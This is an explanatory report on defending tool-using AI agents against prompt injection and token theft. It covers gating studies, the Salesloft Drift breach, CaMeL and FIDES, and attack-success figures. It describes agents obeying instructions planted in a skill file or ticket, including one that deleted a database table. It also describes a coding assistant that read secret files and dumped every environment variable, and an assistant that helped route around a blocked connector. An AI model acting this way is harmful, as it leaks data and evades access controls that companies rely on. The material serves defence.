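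Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email from Dana. The agent only has to find the email, read it and summarise it, so the model never receives a tool that sends or deletes email. If the user asks for a reply, the model receives the sending tool only after the agent has found the email, a trusted step has confirmed the recipient, and the agent has written a draft.

When several routes lead to the goal, the program chooses the one with the lowest score:

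score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1, and a high-risk tool adds 4. The developer sets λ, which determines how strongly the program avoids risk. At the recommended setting of 2, one high-risk step counts as much as nine low-risk ones.

Iyer and Suresh Babu compared five ways to choose which of about 100 tools an agent can see. Their simulated agent always obeyed an injected instruction if it could see the tool the instruction required.

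| Tools the agent could see | Injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request's keywords | 100% | 100% |
| Those whose requirements were met | 75% | 100% |
| The next ones on the shortest route | 25% | 100% |
| The next ones with risk-aware gating (λ = 2) | 0% | 100% |

They then repeated the last two conditions with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier, using 240 attacks per model in each condition. Every model made the injected call in 25% of trials without gating and 0% with it, and completed all the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool.

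Identical results from seven different models suggest that the tool list determined the outcome. Where the interface supported it, the test required models to choose a tool, which left them little room to refuse. The 25% also comes from the benchmark, because 20 of the 80 attacked tasks offered a risky shortcut. The 0% is therefore a good check that the mechanism works as designed, but it doesn't predict how the method would perform on a real help desk. Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote all the tasks and attacks and have not yet tried the method on an independent benchmark.

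The method also works only if attackers cannot fake the required facts. When the researchers let injected text set a fact such as "recipient confirmed", the attack success rate returned to 25%. Some facts in the benchmark are easy to establish without forgery. For example, reading an email is enough to mark its deletion as approved. A company would want a stricter test, such as confirmation from the user on a separate screen.

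### A ticket tool and a database in one agent

Connectors that seem reasonable separately can be dangerous together. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a developer who asked the AI agent Cursor to carry out a fix from a ticket in Linear, a project-tracking service. Cursor loaded `ticket-work`, a skill (a file of reusable instructions) for handling Linear tickets. It followed an instruction in the skill and deleted the `insurance_claims` database table with all its data.

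This was a staged demonstration. The security vendor Eve Security first published the article, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, republished it in August 2026. Migdal doesn't report which model Cursor used or how often the attack worked. The headline may mislead readers about the cause, since the harmful instruction was in the skill, not in text that a customer had written.

Even so, the setup is plausible. One line in a neglected file could lead the agent to delete a table because the agent had both the Linear and database connectors. It needed the database connector to reach the table, and it would have had no reason to load a skill for handling tickets without the Linear connector.

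The simplest way to prevent a coding agent from dropping database tables is to give it a role without that permission, and to make changes to the database's structure through code that a person reviews. The database can enforce this restriction whether a person or a model issues the command. Migdal argues that existing database permissions fall short because they usually belong to a service account, and instead recommends a program between agents and services that evaluates the intent of each operation.

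A company can also ban combinations of permissions. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a maximum set of permissions for each role, a classifier that narrows that set for the task, and a list of combinations that no agent may hold. For example, a company might not let an agent that loads unreviewed skills change a production database.

*SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published skills and confirmed that 6,590 of them, nearly one in ten, do more than the user's task requires. The paper's software restricts these excess actions. It reduced the number that ran by 88.56% while still letting legitimate tasks finish.

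### Who writes the rules

Because an agent's tasks aren't known in advance, its developer can't list the permissions it needs. Zhu and colleagues point out that writing correct policies by hand also requires security expertise. If a model writes the policies instead, it may make mistakes or an attacker may influence it.

This is a strong objection to writing a new policy for every task, but a weaker one to writing rules for individual tools. A rule such as "Reply only in the current ticket" applies to every ticket the agent answers, so the help desk's engineers can write it once. A company could start with rules for the few tools that can do serious harm and use broader role permissions for the rest.

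### Tasks that nobody foresaw

Rules for each tool help less when the agent's work varies widely. A user may also change the task halfway through. Christodorescu and colleagues note that software could then clear the agent's context and work out new permissions, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the software keeps the context, hostile text in it may influence the new permissions.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent that sets a limit on its permissions before it reads any files, so text in those files cannot raise the limit. A model predicts what the task will require, and ordinary software checks the prediction and turns it into a limit for the whole task. When the agent delegates work, the helper's permissions must fall within that limit. The disadvantage is that a prediction made this early will sometimes leave out something the task needs.

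Predicted permissions can also be too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the wording of a task may be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt can contain a request for broader permissions than the user intended. A prompt could be manipulated this way if an employee pastes a customer's message into it.

### What narrow tools cost

Like the intersection rule, binding the agent to the current ticket prevents it from learning from other customers' tickets. The agent also can't detect a wider problem, such as fifty people losing access in one afternoon. A company can restore some of this ability with another narrow tool, such as a search of solutions that staff have reviewed and stripped of customers' details. But someone has to build and maintain that tool, and staff who find the agent too limited may ask for the broad SQL tool back.

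Published tests give little idea of how much these limits disrupt legitimate work. With λ set to 0.5 instead of 2, causal gating still blocked every injection, but it also blocked half the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool. The program kept choosing a short, risky route and then blocking it. A company that measured only attacks would see no difference between the two settings. *Authorization Architectures* argues that researchers should also report wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users.

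### Misuse within the permissions

None of these methods stops an agent from misusing a permission it has been granted. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within a granted scope, such as when an agent with permission to send email sends one the user didn't want. Iyer and Suresh Babu likewise exclude harmful inputs to a tool the agent is allowed to use.

More detailed checks reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Suppose a company uses ScopeGate to cap each refund at $100 and allow refunds only to verified customers. An attacker with a verified account could still persuade the agent to pay an undeserved $100, and could collect $5,000 over fifty tickets because each refund passes the checks individually. A daily limit for each customer would help, but the company would have to anticipate the need for one.

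The assistant that emails weekly summaries to client companies is harder to fix, because checks on its tools and records do not test whether an email's contents are appropriate for the client who will receive it.

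## How integration tokens are stolen and how to limit them

The rules on an agent's tools apply only to requests that pass through those tools. Someone who steals the agent's integration token can send requests straight to the service without involving the model. In August 2025, attackers did this on a large scale with tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors.

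### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift belongs to Salesloft, a sales software company. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and often support tickets, which Salesforce calls cases. Drift stored the OAuth tokens for these connections in its own cloud systems, so a single intrusion there could expose the records of many companies.

Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated, found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*. They downloaded code and added a guest user there, then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the customers' tokens.

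The thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers counted the records of each type, exported cases and other data in bulk, then searched the results for more credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. They deleted their query jobs afterwards, but the logs remained. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

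CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports Larsen's estimate that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Larsen's figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing, and neither company has published a count of confirmed thefts.

The Drift breach shows what a thief can do with broad, long-lasting tokens, but it is not evidence about prompt injection. Although Drift was an AI agent, the attackers never manipulated a model or needed to interact with Drift. The tokens would have worked the same way if Drift had been an ordinary contact form.

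### What the attackers found in support tickets

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, published the most detailed account by a victim (Cloudflare, 2025). The company used Drift to let visitors to its own website get in touch, and Salesforce to handle support tickets.

The attackers first signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August. Over the next two days they studied how the cases were organised, how staff handled them and how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August they exported the text of the cases in three minutes and 22 seconds. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens.

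Cloudflare does not ask customers to put secrets in tickets, but some do. When it searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. More secrets were probably exposed, because Cloudflare built its scanning tools to find Cloudflare credentials, and customers could also have pasted in AWS keys or database passwords.

Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable secrets like these. Cory Michal of AppOmni explains in IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) that keys found in the stolen data stay valid until each customer replaces them. The food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands in January 2026, five months after the original theft. The news site BleepingComputer reported that the attackers had used data from the Drift thefts.

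### Similar thefts in 2026

The closest 2026 parallel involving an AI tool is the breach of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. A Vercel employee had used an AI tool made by Context.ai. Context.ai later said an intruder appeared to have used a compromised OAuth token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, according to The Hacker News (2026). Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Google account, then their Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems.

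The attacker decrypted some customers' environment variables, the settings where developers often keep API keys and database passwords. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back, but customers had not marked the affected variables. Vercel was not itself a customer of Context.ai, so a review of its official suppliers might well have missed the connection.

The June 2026 breach of Klue resembles Drift more closely, although Klue is a sales-intelligence platform, not an AI agent. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that attackers got in with an old API credential from an abandoned prototype. They pushed a code update that collected customers' OAuth tokens, then used the tokens to copy Salesforce data. The stolen data included support cases, according to *Klue OAuth Breach and Salesforce Data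 Exfiltration*, an alert from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA says more than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected, including the password manager LastPass.

Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported in November that hackers were also harvesting tokens for AI services for "LLM-jacking", which means running language models on someone else's account.

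### Leaks during ordinary work

Agents can also expose credentials when nobody is attacking. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two cases that the security company NordLayer published in November 2026. NordLayer found them with AI Scout, its own product for monitoring agents.

In the first, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a configuration file. The file also held production passwords, a token for a human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to the outside AI service that ran the model. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more credentials. It then acknowledged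 the leak and recommended replacing the exposed credentials.

The file was the main problem because the assistant could not get the one token it needed without seeing several others. The project's own instructions directed the assistant to that file.

In the second case, an employee wanted an assistant to read pages in Confluence, Atlassian's documentation platform, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether an API token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika attributes such cases to agents not knowing company rules, but here the employee proposed the workaround. The company had restricted the connector, but Confluence still accepted personal tokens. A restriction inside Confluence, or a ban on personal tokens, would have applied to both routes.

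Credentials often sit in files like the one in the first case because many integrations offer no better option. Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025) examined the published third-party plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot in *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*. Of these plugins, 75% accepted API keys, 20% accepted a plain username and password, and only 5% supported OAuth. They also found that any account on the same computer could read the default configuration files for Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code, where users often store keys as plain text. The study comes from Okta, which sells identity software. It dates from June 2025, so the shares may have changed.

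Some of these files end up in public. In August 2026, Gridinsoft's *Leaked n8n API Tokens Exposed 321 Live Instances* described working tokens for n8n, a program that automates tasks across services. The security company GitGuardian had traced them to publicly shared code, including settings files for AI coding assistants.

### Two vendors' figures

In a survey by 1Password, 40% of developers said they give agents persistent access, meaning access that nobody revokes when the task ends (Atwell, 2026, *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*). The survey question is fairly clear, and developers should know the answer. 1Password surveyed 1,000 full-time employees of US companies with at least 250 staff between 26 May and 3 June 2026. Half were developers or engineers, and half worked in IT or security. 1Password sells a password manager and tools for controlling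 agents' credentials.

Two other results are easier to misread:

- 47% of developers agreed that an agent of theirs had taken "an unintended action after following instructions embedded in untrusted content". The wording covers harmless surprises as well as attacks, and respondents had to work out the cause for themselves.
- 33% of developers who use agents said their company had suffered a security incident from overprivileged "non-human identities". The term includes every service account and API key, so the figure does not show that agents caused the incidents.

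Respondents at 41% of organisations also said that agents access data without approval. Atwell concedes that people can only give their best guess about what agents access, since 71% reported gaps in knowing which agents use which credentials.

Token Security sells software that finds and restricts agents. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* draws on its customers' systems, which avoids the problem of people guessing. It found that 65.4% of "agentic chatbots", chatbots with access to company systems or data, had never been used since somebody created them, yet their access was still active. Of the actions these chatbots could take in outside services, 51% relied on hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. Token Security does not say how many customers or chatbots it examined, and companies that buy its software may not be typical. (These numbers are separate from a January 2026 survey of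 418 IT and security professionals, which Token Security paid for and the Cloud Security Alliance conducted.)

Both companies profit if readers are worried, and neither set of figures measures how often thieves use the leftover access. The figures do support the narrower conclusion that long-lasting credentials are common among the companies studied.

### Narrow scopes

A narrower token scope could have limited what the Drift attackers exported. A website chat agent may need to create a contact or look up the customer it is talking to, but it probably does not need to download every support case.

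The attackers also stole tokens for Drift Email, which connects to Google Workspace, and used them to open a very small number of email accounts. Larsen and colleagues note that these tokens could open only the accounts in a company that somebody had specifically connected to Drift. The search software company Elastic found that one of its email accounts was exposed this way, while its Salesforce system was unaffected. Another company lost the text of its support cases, and the difference was largely due to what each had connected.

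Scopes can limit a token only as finely as the service defines them. Salesforce's general API scope lets an app do anything the connected account can do, so a company also has to restrict that account. For this reason, Cloudflare advises against giving vendors administrator accounts.

Atlassian's MCP server offered even coarser controls when Winterford and colleagues studied it in 2025. An administrator could not let agents edit Confluence pages without also letting them change Jira tickets, and could not keep them out of particular projects. An agent could access whatever its user could. Supabase's single permission for reading a whole database has much the same drawback.

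A company in this position can have the agent use narrow tools instead of calling the service directly, but the program that runs those tools still has to hold the broad token, so it needs strong protection.

### Short expiry

OAuth normally uses two kinds of token. The app sends an access token with each request, and this token usually expires within minutes or hours. A refresh token lasts much longer, and the app uses it to get new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (2026) reports that the Drift attackers stole refresh tokens as well.

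Cloudflare's timeline makes it possible to compare the two. Suppose the attackers had stolen only a ten-minute access token, issued just before they first signed in:

| Attackers' action | Time since first sign-in | Ten-minute access token | Refresh token |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the types of records | 1 second | Works | Works |
| Run the first broad query on cases | 21 hours | Expired | Works |
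| Export all the cases | 4 days and 13 hours | Expired | Works |
| Sign in after the revocation of 20 August | More than 7 days | Expired | Revoked |

A ten-minute token would have expired before the attackers read a single case. But they had no need to hurry. The export took less than three and a half minutes, so a well-prepared attacker could have finished it before the token expired. Short expiry works better against slow thefts. In the Klue breach, the copying went on for more than six hours in some networks, according to ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data*, so the thieves would have needed at least 36 ten-minute tokens in a row.

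A thief who remains inside the app's systems can also keep collecting new tokens. This might have been possible at Salesloft and Drift, where Mandiant dates the suspicious activity from 22 March to 5 September 2025. An app that works when no user is present needs a long-lived credential, usually a refresh token or a client secret, to obtain its short-lived tokens. Short expiry therefore achieves little if the app keeps its refresh tokens in the same place as its access tokens.

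A service can partly remedy this by replacing the refresh token each time the app uses it, and cancelling the whole series if anyone presents an old one. If Drift's tokens had worked this way, Drift and the thieves would soon have presented the same token, and the service could have detected the theft and cut off both.

### Binding a token to one service or one holder

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. Two internet standards narrow this in different ways.

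RFC 8707 binds a token to one service. When an app requests a token, it adds a `resource` parameter with the address of the service it wants to use. The authorisation server, which issues tokens, writes that address into the token as its intended audience, and any other service should refuse it. This protects a user who connects an agent to a dishonest server, because the server cannot use the token it receives to access the help desk. This restriction would not have helped against the Drift attackers, who used Salesforce tokens to access Salesforce.

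RFC 9449 binds a token to one holder, using a method called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). It works in four steps:

1. The app creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. With each request, the app sends a short proof signed with the private key. The proof covers the type of request, its web address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
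4. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the one named in the token.

A thief with only the token cannot produce the proof. Whether DPoP would have stopped the Drift export depends on where Drift kept its private keys. If the keys had been in the same AWS environment as the tokens, the attackers could probably have taken both. Separate hardware that signs proofs but never releases the keys would have forced the attackers to keep working through Drift's systems.

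Restricting a token to certain network addresses is cruder but easier. Salesloft said that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses. The attackers reached Cloudflare's data from two others, both on Salesloft's list of malicious addresses. A rule that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's addresses would have blocked every attacker sign-in that Cloudflare recorded, unless the attackers had routed their requests through Drift. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's advice to clients, repeats Okta's recommendation to combine address restrictions with DPoP.

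### What MCP requires

The current authorisation rules from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, dated 28 July, make binding to one service a requirement. They treat the MCP server as the service that accepts tokens and the agent's application as the client that requests them. A separate authorisation server signs the user in and issues the tokens. The main rules on tokens are:

- The client must include the `resource` parameter both when it asks for authorisation and when it asks for the token.
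- The server must check that the authorisation server issued the token specifically for it.
- The server must not pass the client's token on to another service.
- The client must keep its own credentials tied to the authorisation server that issued them, and must not use them with a different one.

The ban on passing tokens through matters most for help desks. An MCP server for tickets usually has to call the help desk's API. A lazy design forwards the agent's token, so the help desk has to accept a token meant for something else, its log may attribute the request to the wrong program, and a thief who takes the token from either system can use it at both. The rules require the MCP server to obtain a separate token for the help desk. A company can give that token narrower permissions and revoke it without affecting the first.

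The `resource` parameter binds a token only if the authorisation server supports it, and sending it doesn't help if the server receiving the token never checks the token's audience. WorkOS (2026) notes that clients have been required to send the parameter since June 2025, but that developers still widely omit both the parameter and the audience check.

Authorisation as a whole is also optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the rules for it apply only to servers that communicate over the web. Under the November 2025 revision, local servers, which run on the user's computer, should take credentials from the environment instead. In practice this often means storing a long-lived key in a configuration file, which is how the assistant in NordLayer's first case could read so many secrets.

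### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

RFC 8693 defines the token exchange behind the separate agent identities that NIST favours. The agent's program sends the authorisation server one token that represents the user and another that represents the agent, along with the service and scope it wants. If the company's policy allows the combination, the server returns a new token. For a hypothetical employee called Maria, it might contain:

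```json
{
  "sub": "maria@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "ticket-agent" },
  "aud": "https://helpdesk.company.example",
  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "exp": 1796472600
}
```

The `sub` field identifies Maria as the user, and `act` identifies the agent acting for her. The other fields restrict the token to reading tickets from one help desk until a fixed expiry time.

Token exchange would have done little for Drift's main connection, since an anonymous website visitor has no Salesforce account for the token to name. It is more useful for agents that work for employees. Winterford and colleagues describe a proposed extension in which a company's sign-in system decides which agents may obtain tokens for which applications, so an administrator can set the policy in one place. Current and former Okta architects wrote the proposal, and Okta would probably benefit from its adoption, but it addresses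 the lack of central control that Winterford and colleagues found at Atlassian.

### Keeping tokens away from the model

A token broker is a program that stores credentials and adds them to requests after the model has proposed a call. For example, when the model writes `get_ticket`, the broker attaches the help desk token to the request and removes any credential from the response. The token never enters the model's input, so no instruction in a ticket can make the model repeat it. A broker could have prevented Okta's test agents from handing over their tokens, and it could have let NordLayer's assistant use GitLab without opening the file.

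The broker has to run where the agent cannot inspect it. If both run under the same account, an agent with permission to run commands may be able to read the broker's files or memory. In NordLayer's case, an agent retrieved every environment variable while trying to finish its work, which shows how readily this kind of access can happen.

1Password is building a broker that ties each credential to a specific agent and the person who authorised it, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*. However, attackers can steal the tokens that a broker stores. Drift was in a sense already a broker, and attackers took its tokens from cloud storage, not from a model's input. A company that moves hundreds of tokens from scattered files into one broker makes leaks through agents much less likely, but it also creates a more valuable target than the `integration_tokens`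 table in the Supabase demonstration. A broker that obtains a short-lived token for each task is safer than one that stores long-lived tokens.

### Removing secrets from tickets

The Drift attackers would have gained far less, even by exporting every case, if the cases had contained no credentials. Support software can scan each message when it arrives and replace anything that looks like a key before storing the ticket or showing it to an agent.

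Some keys are easy to recognise by their prefix. Long-term AWS key identifiers, for example, begin with AKIA, and Larsen and colleagues advise victims to search for that string. Cloudflare's scan also measured entropy, or how random a string looks, which catches keys with no fixed prefix. These methods miss passwords made of ordinary words, and they can wrongly remove order numbers or parts of a log that support staff need. Screenshots are harder to scan because the software first has to read the text in the image.

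The customer should revoke any secret found in a ticket, even after it is deleted, because a copy may remain in an email or a backup. If the company that runs the help desk also issued the secret, as with Cloudflare's 104 tokens, the company can revoke it as soon as the scan finds it.

Scanning also works against both thieves and hostile tickets. An agent that follows an injected instruction cannot leak a password that has been removed from the record it reads. Few other token controls help in both cases, so a company with limited time should probably start with scanning.

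### Alerts and revocation

The Drift attackers used valid tokens from an approved app, so sign-in checks had little to detect. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft and Salesforce have since added tools that record which connected app made each request, which scopes it has and how much data it queries. A company using these tools can then set an alert for unusual use.

Such an alert could have helped Cloudflare. The attackers ran their first broad query on cases more than three and a half days before the export, which left enough time to investigate. An alert on the export itself would have come too late for a person to act. The service has to limit a three-minute bulk download automatically, for instance by blocking bulk exports for any app that has never made one. ThaiCERT reports that the Klue thieves made nearly 1,000 requests in 15 minutes, more than one a second, which even a simple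 limit should have caught.

Microsoft's tools also list apps that have been inactive for 90 days or more but still have live permissions. Klue's attackers got in with a similar unused credential that still worked. It was in Klue's own systems, not in Salesforce, so Klue would have needed a similar check of its own credentials. If Token Security's figure for unused chatbots is roughly right, many companies could remove a lot of access without anyone noticing.

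How fast a company can revoke a token depends on the type of token. Salesloft invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once by replacing the keys it managed centrally. It could not do this for customers who had connected Drift through API keys, so it had to ask each of them to revoke the keys in every connected service. Easier revocation is a strong reason to prefer OAuth, in addition to scopes and expiry.

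Revoking a stolen token stops further use of it but does not undo changes the intruder has made. Gridinsoft points out that an intruder with an n8n token may have altered an automated workflow, which will keep running after the company revokes the token. Responders also have to look for such changes and replace any other credential the intruder could have read.

### Misusing a valid token through the agent

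If a company uses all of these controls, its agent gets a ten-minute token for each task, bound to the help desk and to the agent's own key, and a broker keeps the token out of the model's input. That token would be almost useless to a thief, but the author of a hostile ticket doesn't need to steal it. The agent is still a confused deputy, so the ticket can trick it into misusing its own access, and every check on the token passes because the agent is the one using it.

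In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, describes how this could happen in a support system with several agents. Someone submits a ticket requesting an urgent password reset on an administrator's account and includes the account number. The first agent extracts the number and passes the task to a second agent that resets passwords. The second agent has a valid permission and trusts the first, so it resets the password. Neither agent checks whether that person has any right to the account.

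In this hypothetical example, the missing check is whether the account belongs to the person requesting the reset. Narrowing the second agent's scope would not help, because its whole purpose is to reset passwords. As with the tools bound to the current ticket, ordinary software has to set the account, here from the sender's verified sign-in, and refuse to reset any other. This works only if the sign-in is reliable, which it was not in the BodySnatcher case.

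## Controlling where data can go

A support agent may need permission to read customers' account histories and to send replies. Checking each permission separately does not stop the agent from putting one customer's history into a reply to another customer. The assistant that emails weekly summaries to client companies has the same problem. To address it, information-flow control labels data by origin and secrecy, then checks the labels before the data influences an action or leaves through an outlet. An outlet is any channel that can carry data out of the agent's control, such as a ticket reply, an email or a web request.

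### Two labels and how they combine

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give each piece of data a secrecy label, which lists who may read it, and a trust label, which records whether an outsider could have written it.

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter version of each label:

readers(*x* and *y* combined) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

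The combination of *x* and *y* is trusted only if both are. A model's output may depend on anything in its input, so the program normally gives the output the combined label of the whole input.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle some unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the numbers but isn't cleared to see them. The permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} for Priya's email and {Alex, Marco} for Marco's, so only Alex may read a reply based on both, and the agent cannot send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send the reply.

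Costa and colleagues use the labels in two rules:

- **Trust rule:** the agent may take a consequential action, such as paying a bill or changing a record, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.
- **Release rule:** data may leave through an outlet only if everyone who can read that outlet is on the data's list of readers.

The release rule limits what a successful prompt injection can leak, but it does not prevent the injection. Ordinary software applies both rules, so the text in a ticket cannot override them.

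### The token-leaking ticket, step by step

In the Supabase demonstration, a customer's ticket led a coding assistant to post stored tokens where the customer could read them. The company could have labelled the customer's message as untrusted and readable by staff and that customer, and the tokens as trusted and readable only by developers.

| Step | Label of the model's input afterwards | Decision |
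|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for the latest tickets | Trusted, readable by anyone | No tool call yet |
| The agent reads the attacker's ticket | Untrusted, readable by staff and the attacker | Allowed |
| The agent follows the ticket and reads the tokens | Untrusted, readable by developers only | Allowed, because nothing leaves |
| The agent proposes to post the tokens in the ticket | Unchanged | Refused under both rules |

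The release rule blocks the post because the attacker can read the thread but is not authorized to read the tokens. The trust rule blocks it because untrusted text influenced the decision to write. The attacker fools the model at the third step, but the tokens stay inside the company's systems, provided the company runs the model. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a bug report containing instructions for an agent to publish a file of secrets.

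This would be harder in practice for two reasons. First, the assistant did everything through `execute_sql`, so the labelling software would have to work out which tables each query touches and know that customers can read one of them. Christodorescu and colleagues note that label-based designs assume tools with clear meanings, which a general SQL tool lacks. Second, "the latest tickets" would normally come from several customers. Only staff may read all of them, so once the agent had read them together, the labels would block even a harmless reply to any customer.

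### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) prevents untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL builds on Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, which separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted content.

If a manager asks for a summary of today's tickets to go to a colleague called Dana, CaMeL works as follows:

1. A planning model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but no tickets. It writes a short program that fetches the tickets, has them summarised and sends the result to Dana.
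2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the tickets and writes the summary. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the summary with tags that record its origin and permitted readers, and checks them against the company's policies before sending it.

If the user's request, the tool descriptions and the interpreter can be trusted, CaMeL guarantees that the agent makes only calls that the plan provides for. Untrusted text can still corrupt the data and, if the plan has branches, influence which one runs. For instance, a hostile ticket could make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

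Corrupted data can cause harm even when an agent's plan stays the same. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a homeowner asked an agent to give door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker added text to the message that gave a different ID. CaMeL carried out its plan exactly and gave the attacker access. A policy against using IDs from untrusted messages would have prevented this, but it would also have kept the daughter out.

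*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test of CaMeL. It adapts AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, so that several agents share the work. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had rates of 36.1% and 24.6% without CaMeL. Claude Fable 5's rate was only 1.5% without it and GPT-5.5's was zero, so these attacks are now too weak to be a good test of a defence for current models.

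The remaining 0.2% came from one agent passing untrusted text to another as an instruction. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the request as if its user had written it and added the email to its plan. The researchers' extended version, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded against it.

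They tested both versions with no data-flow policies, so the results measure the protection from fixed plans and not from labels.

CaMeL also makes agents less capable. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step industrial tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One reason is that the planner must write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of that output. Stronger models usually handled this better.

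A November 2026 test, reported in *The Devil is in the Context*, was less favourable to CaMeL. No attack from a selection of older cases succeeded, with or without a defence, because the underlying model was recent. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, a filter that uses a model to find injected text, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, so there may have been as few as 40 cases. The difference between 2.5% and 7.5% could therefore be only two attacks, but the difference in completed tasks is too large to dismiss.

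### FIDES: tracking labels through the agent

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model sees results and chooses its next step. A program maintains a label for the whole conversation. If a tool's result would make that label stricter, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then do one of three things:

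- Pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
- Have a quarantined model answer a question about it.
- Open it, after which the conversation takes on the stricter label and the rules may block later calls.

A company can limit the quarantined model to answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no. An agent could ask it whether an email contains a meeting request, receive only "yes", and create the event using details the agent never reads. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so a company can reasonably let it influence actions that longer untrusted text should not be allowed to influence.

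FIDES assumes that the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the labels are trustworthy. It guarantees that secret data cannot flow directly to a destination whose readers lack clearance, and that the agent takes no action the trust rule forbids.

Costa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent fell for 152 injections. FIDES allowed 21 with its rules off and none with them on. The ordinary agent also allowed none once it had the same rules, so the rules provided the security. Hiding data in variables helped the agent complete more tasks under those rules, except in the travel tasks:

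| Tasks completed, no attack | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger model at the time, it completed 68% of the travel tasks, so some of the loss came from GPT-4o handling variables badly. The loss would probably be smaller with current models, as it was with CaMeL.

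The zero attack rate also depended on unusually good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

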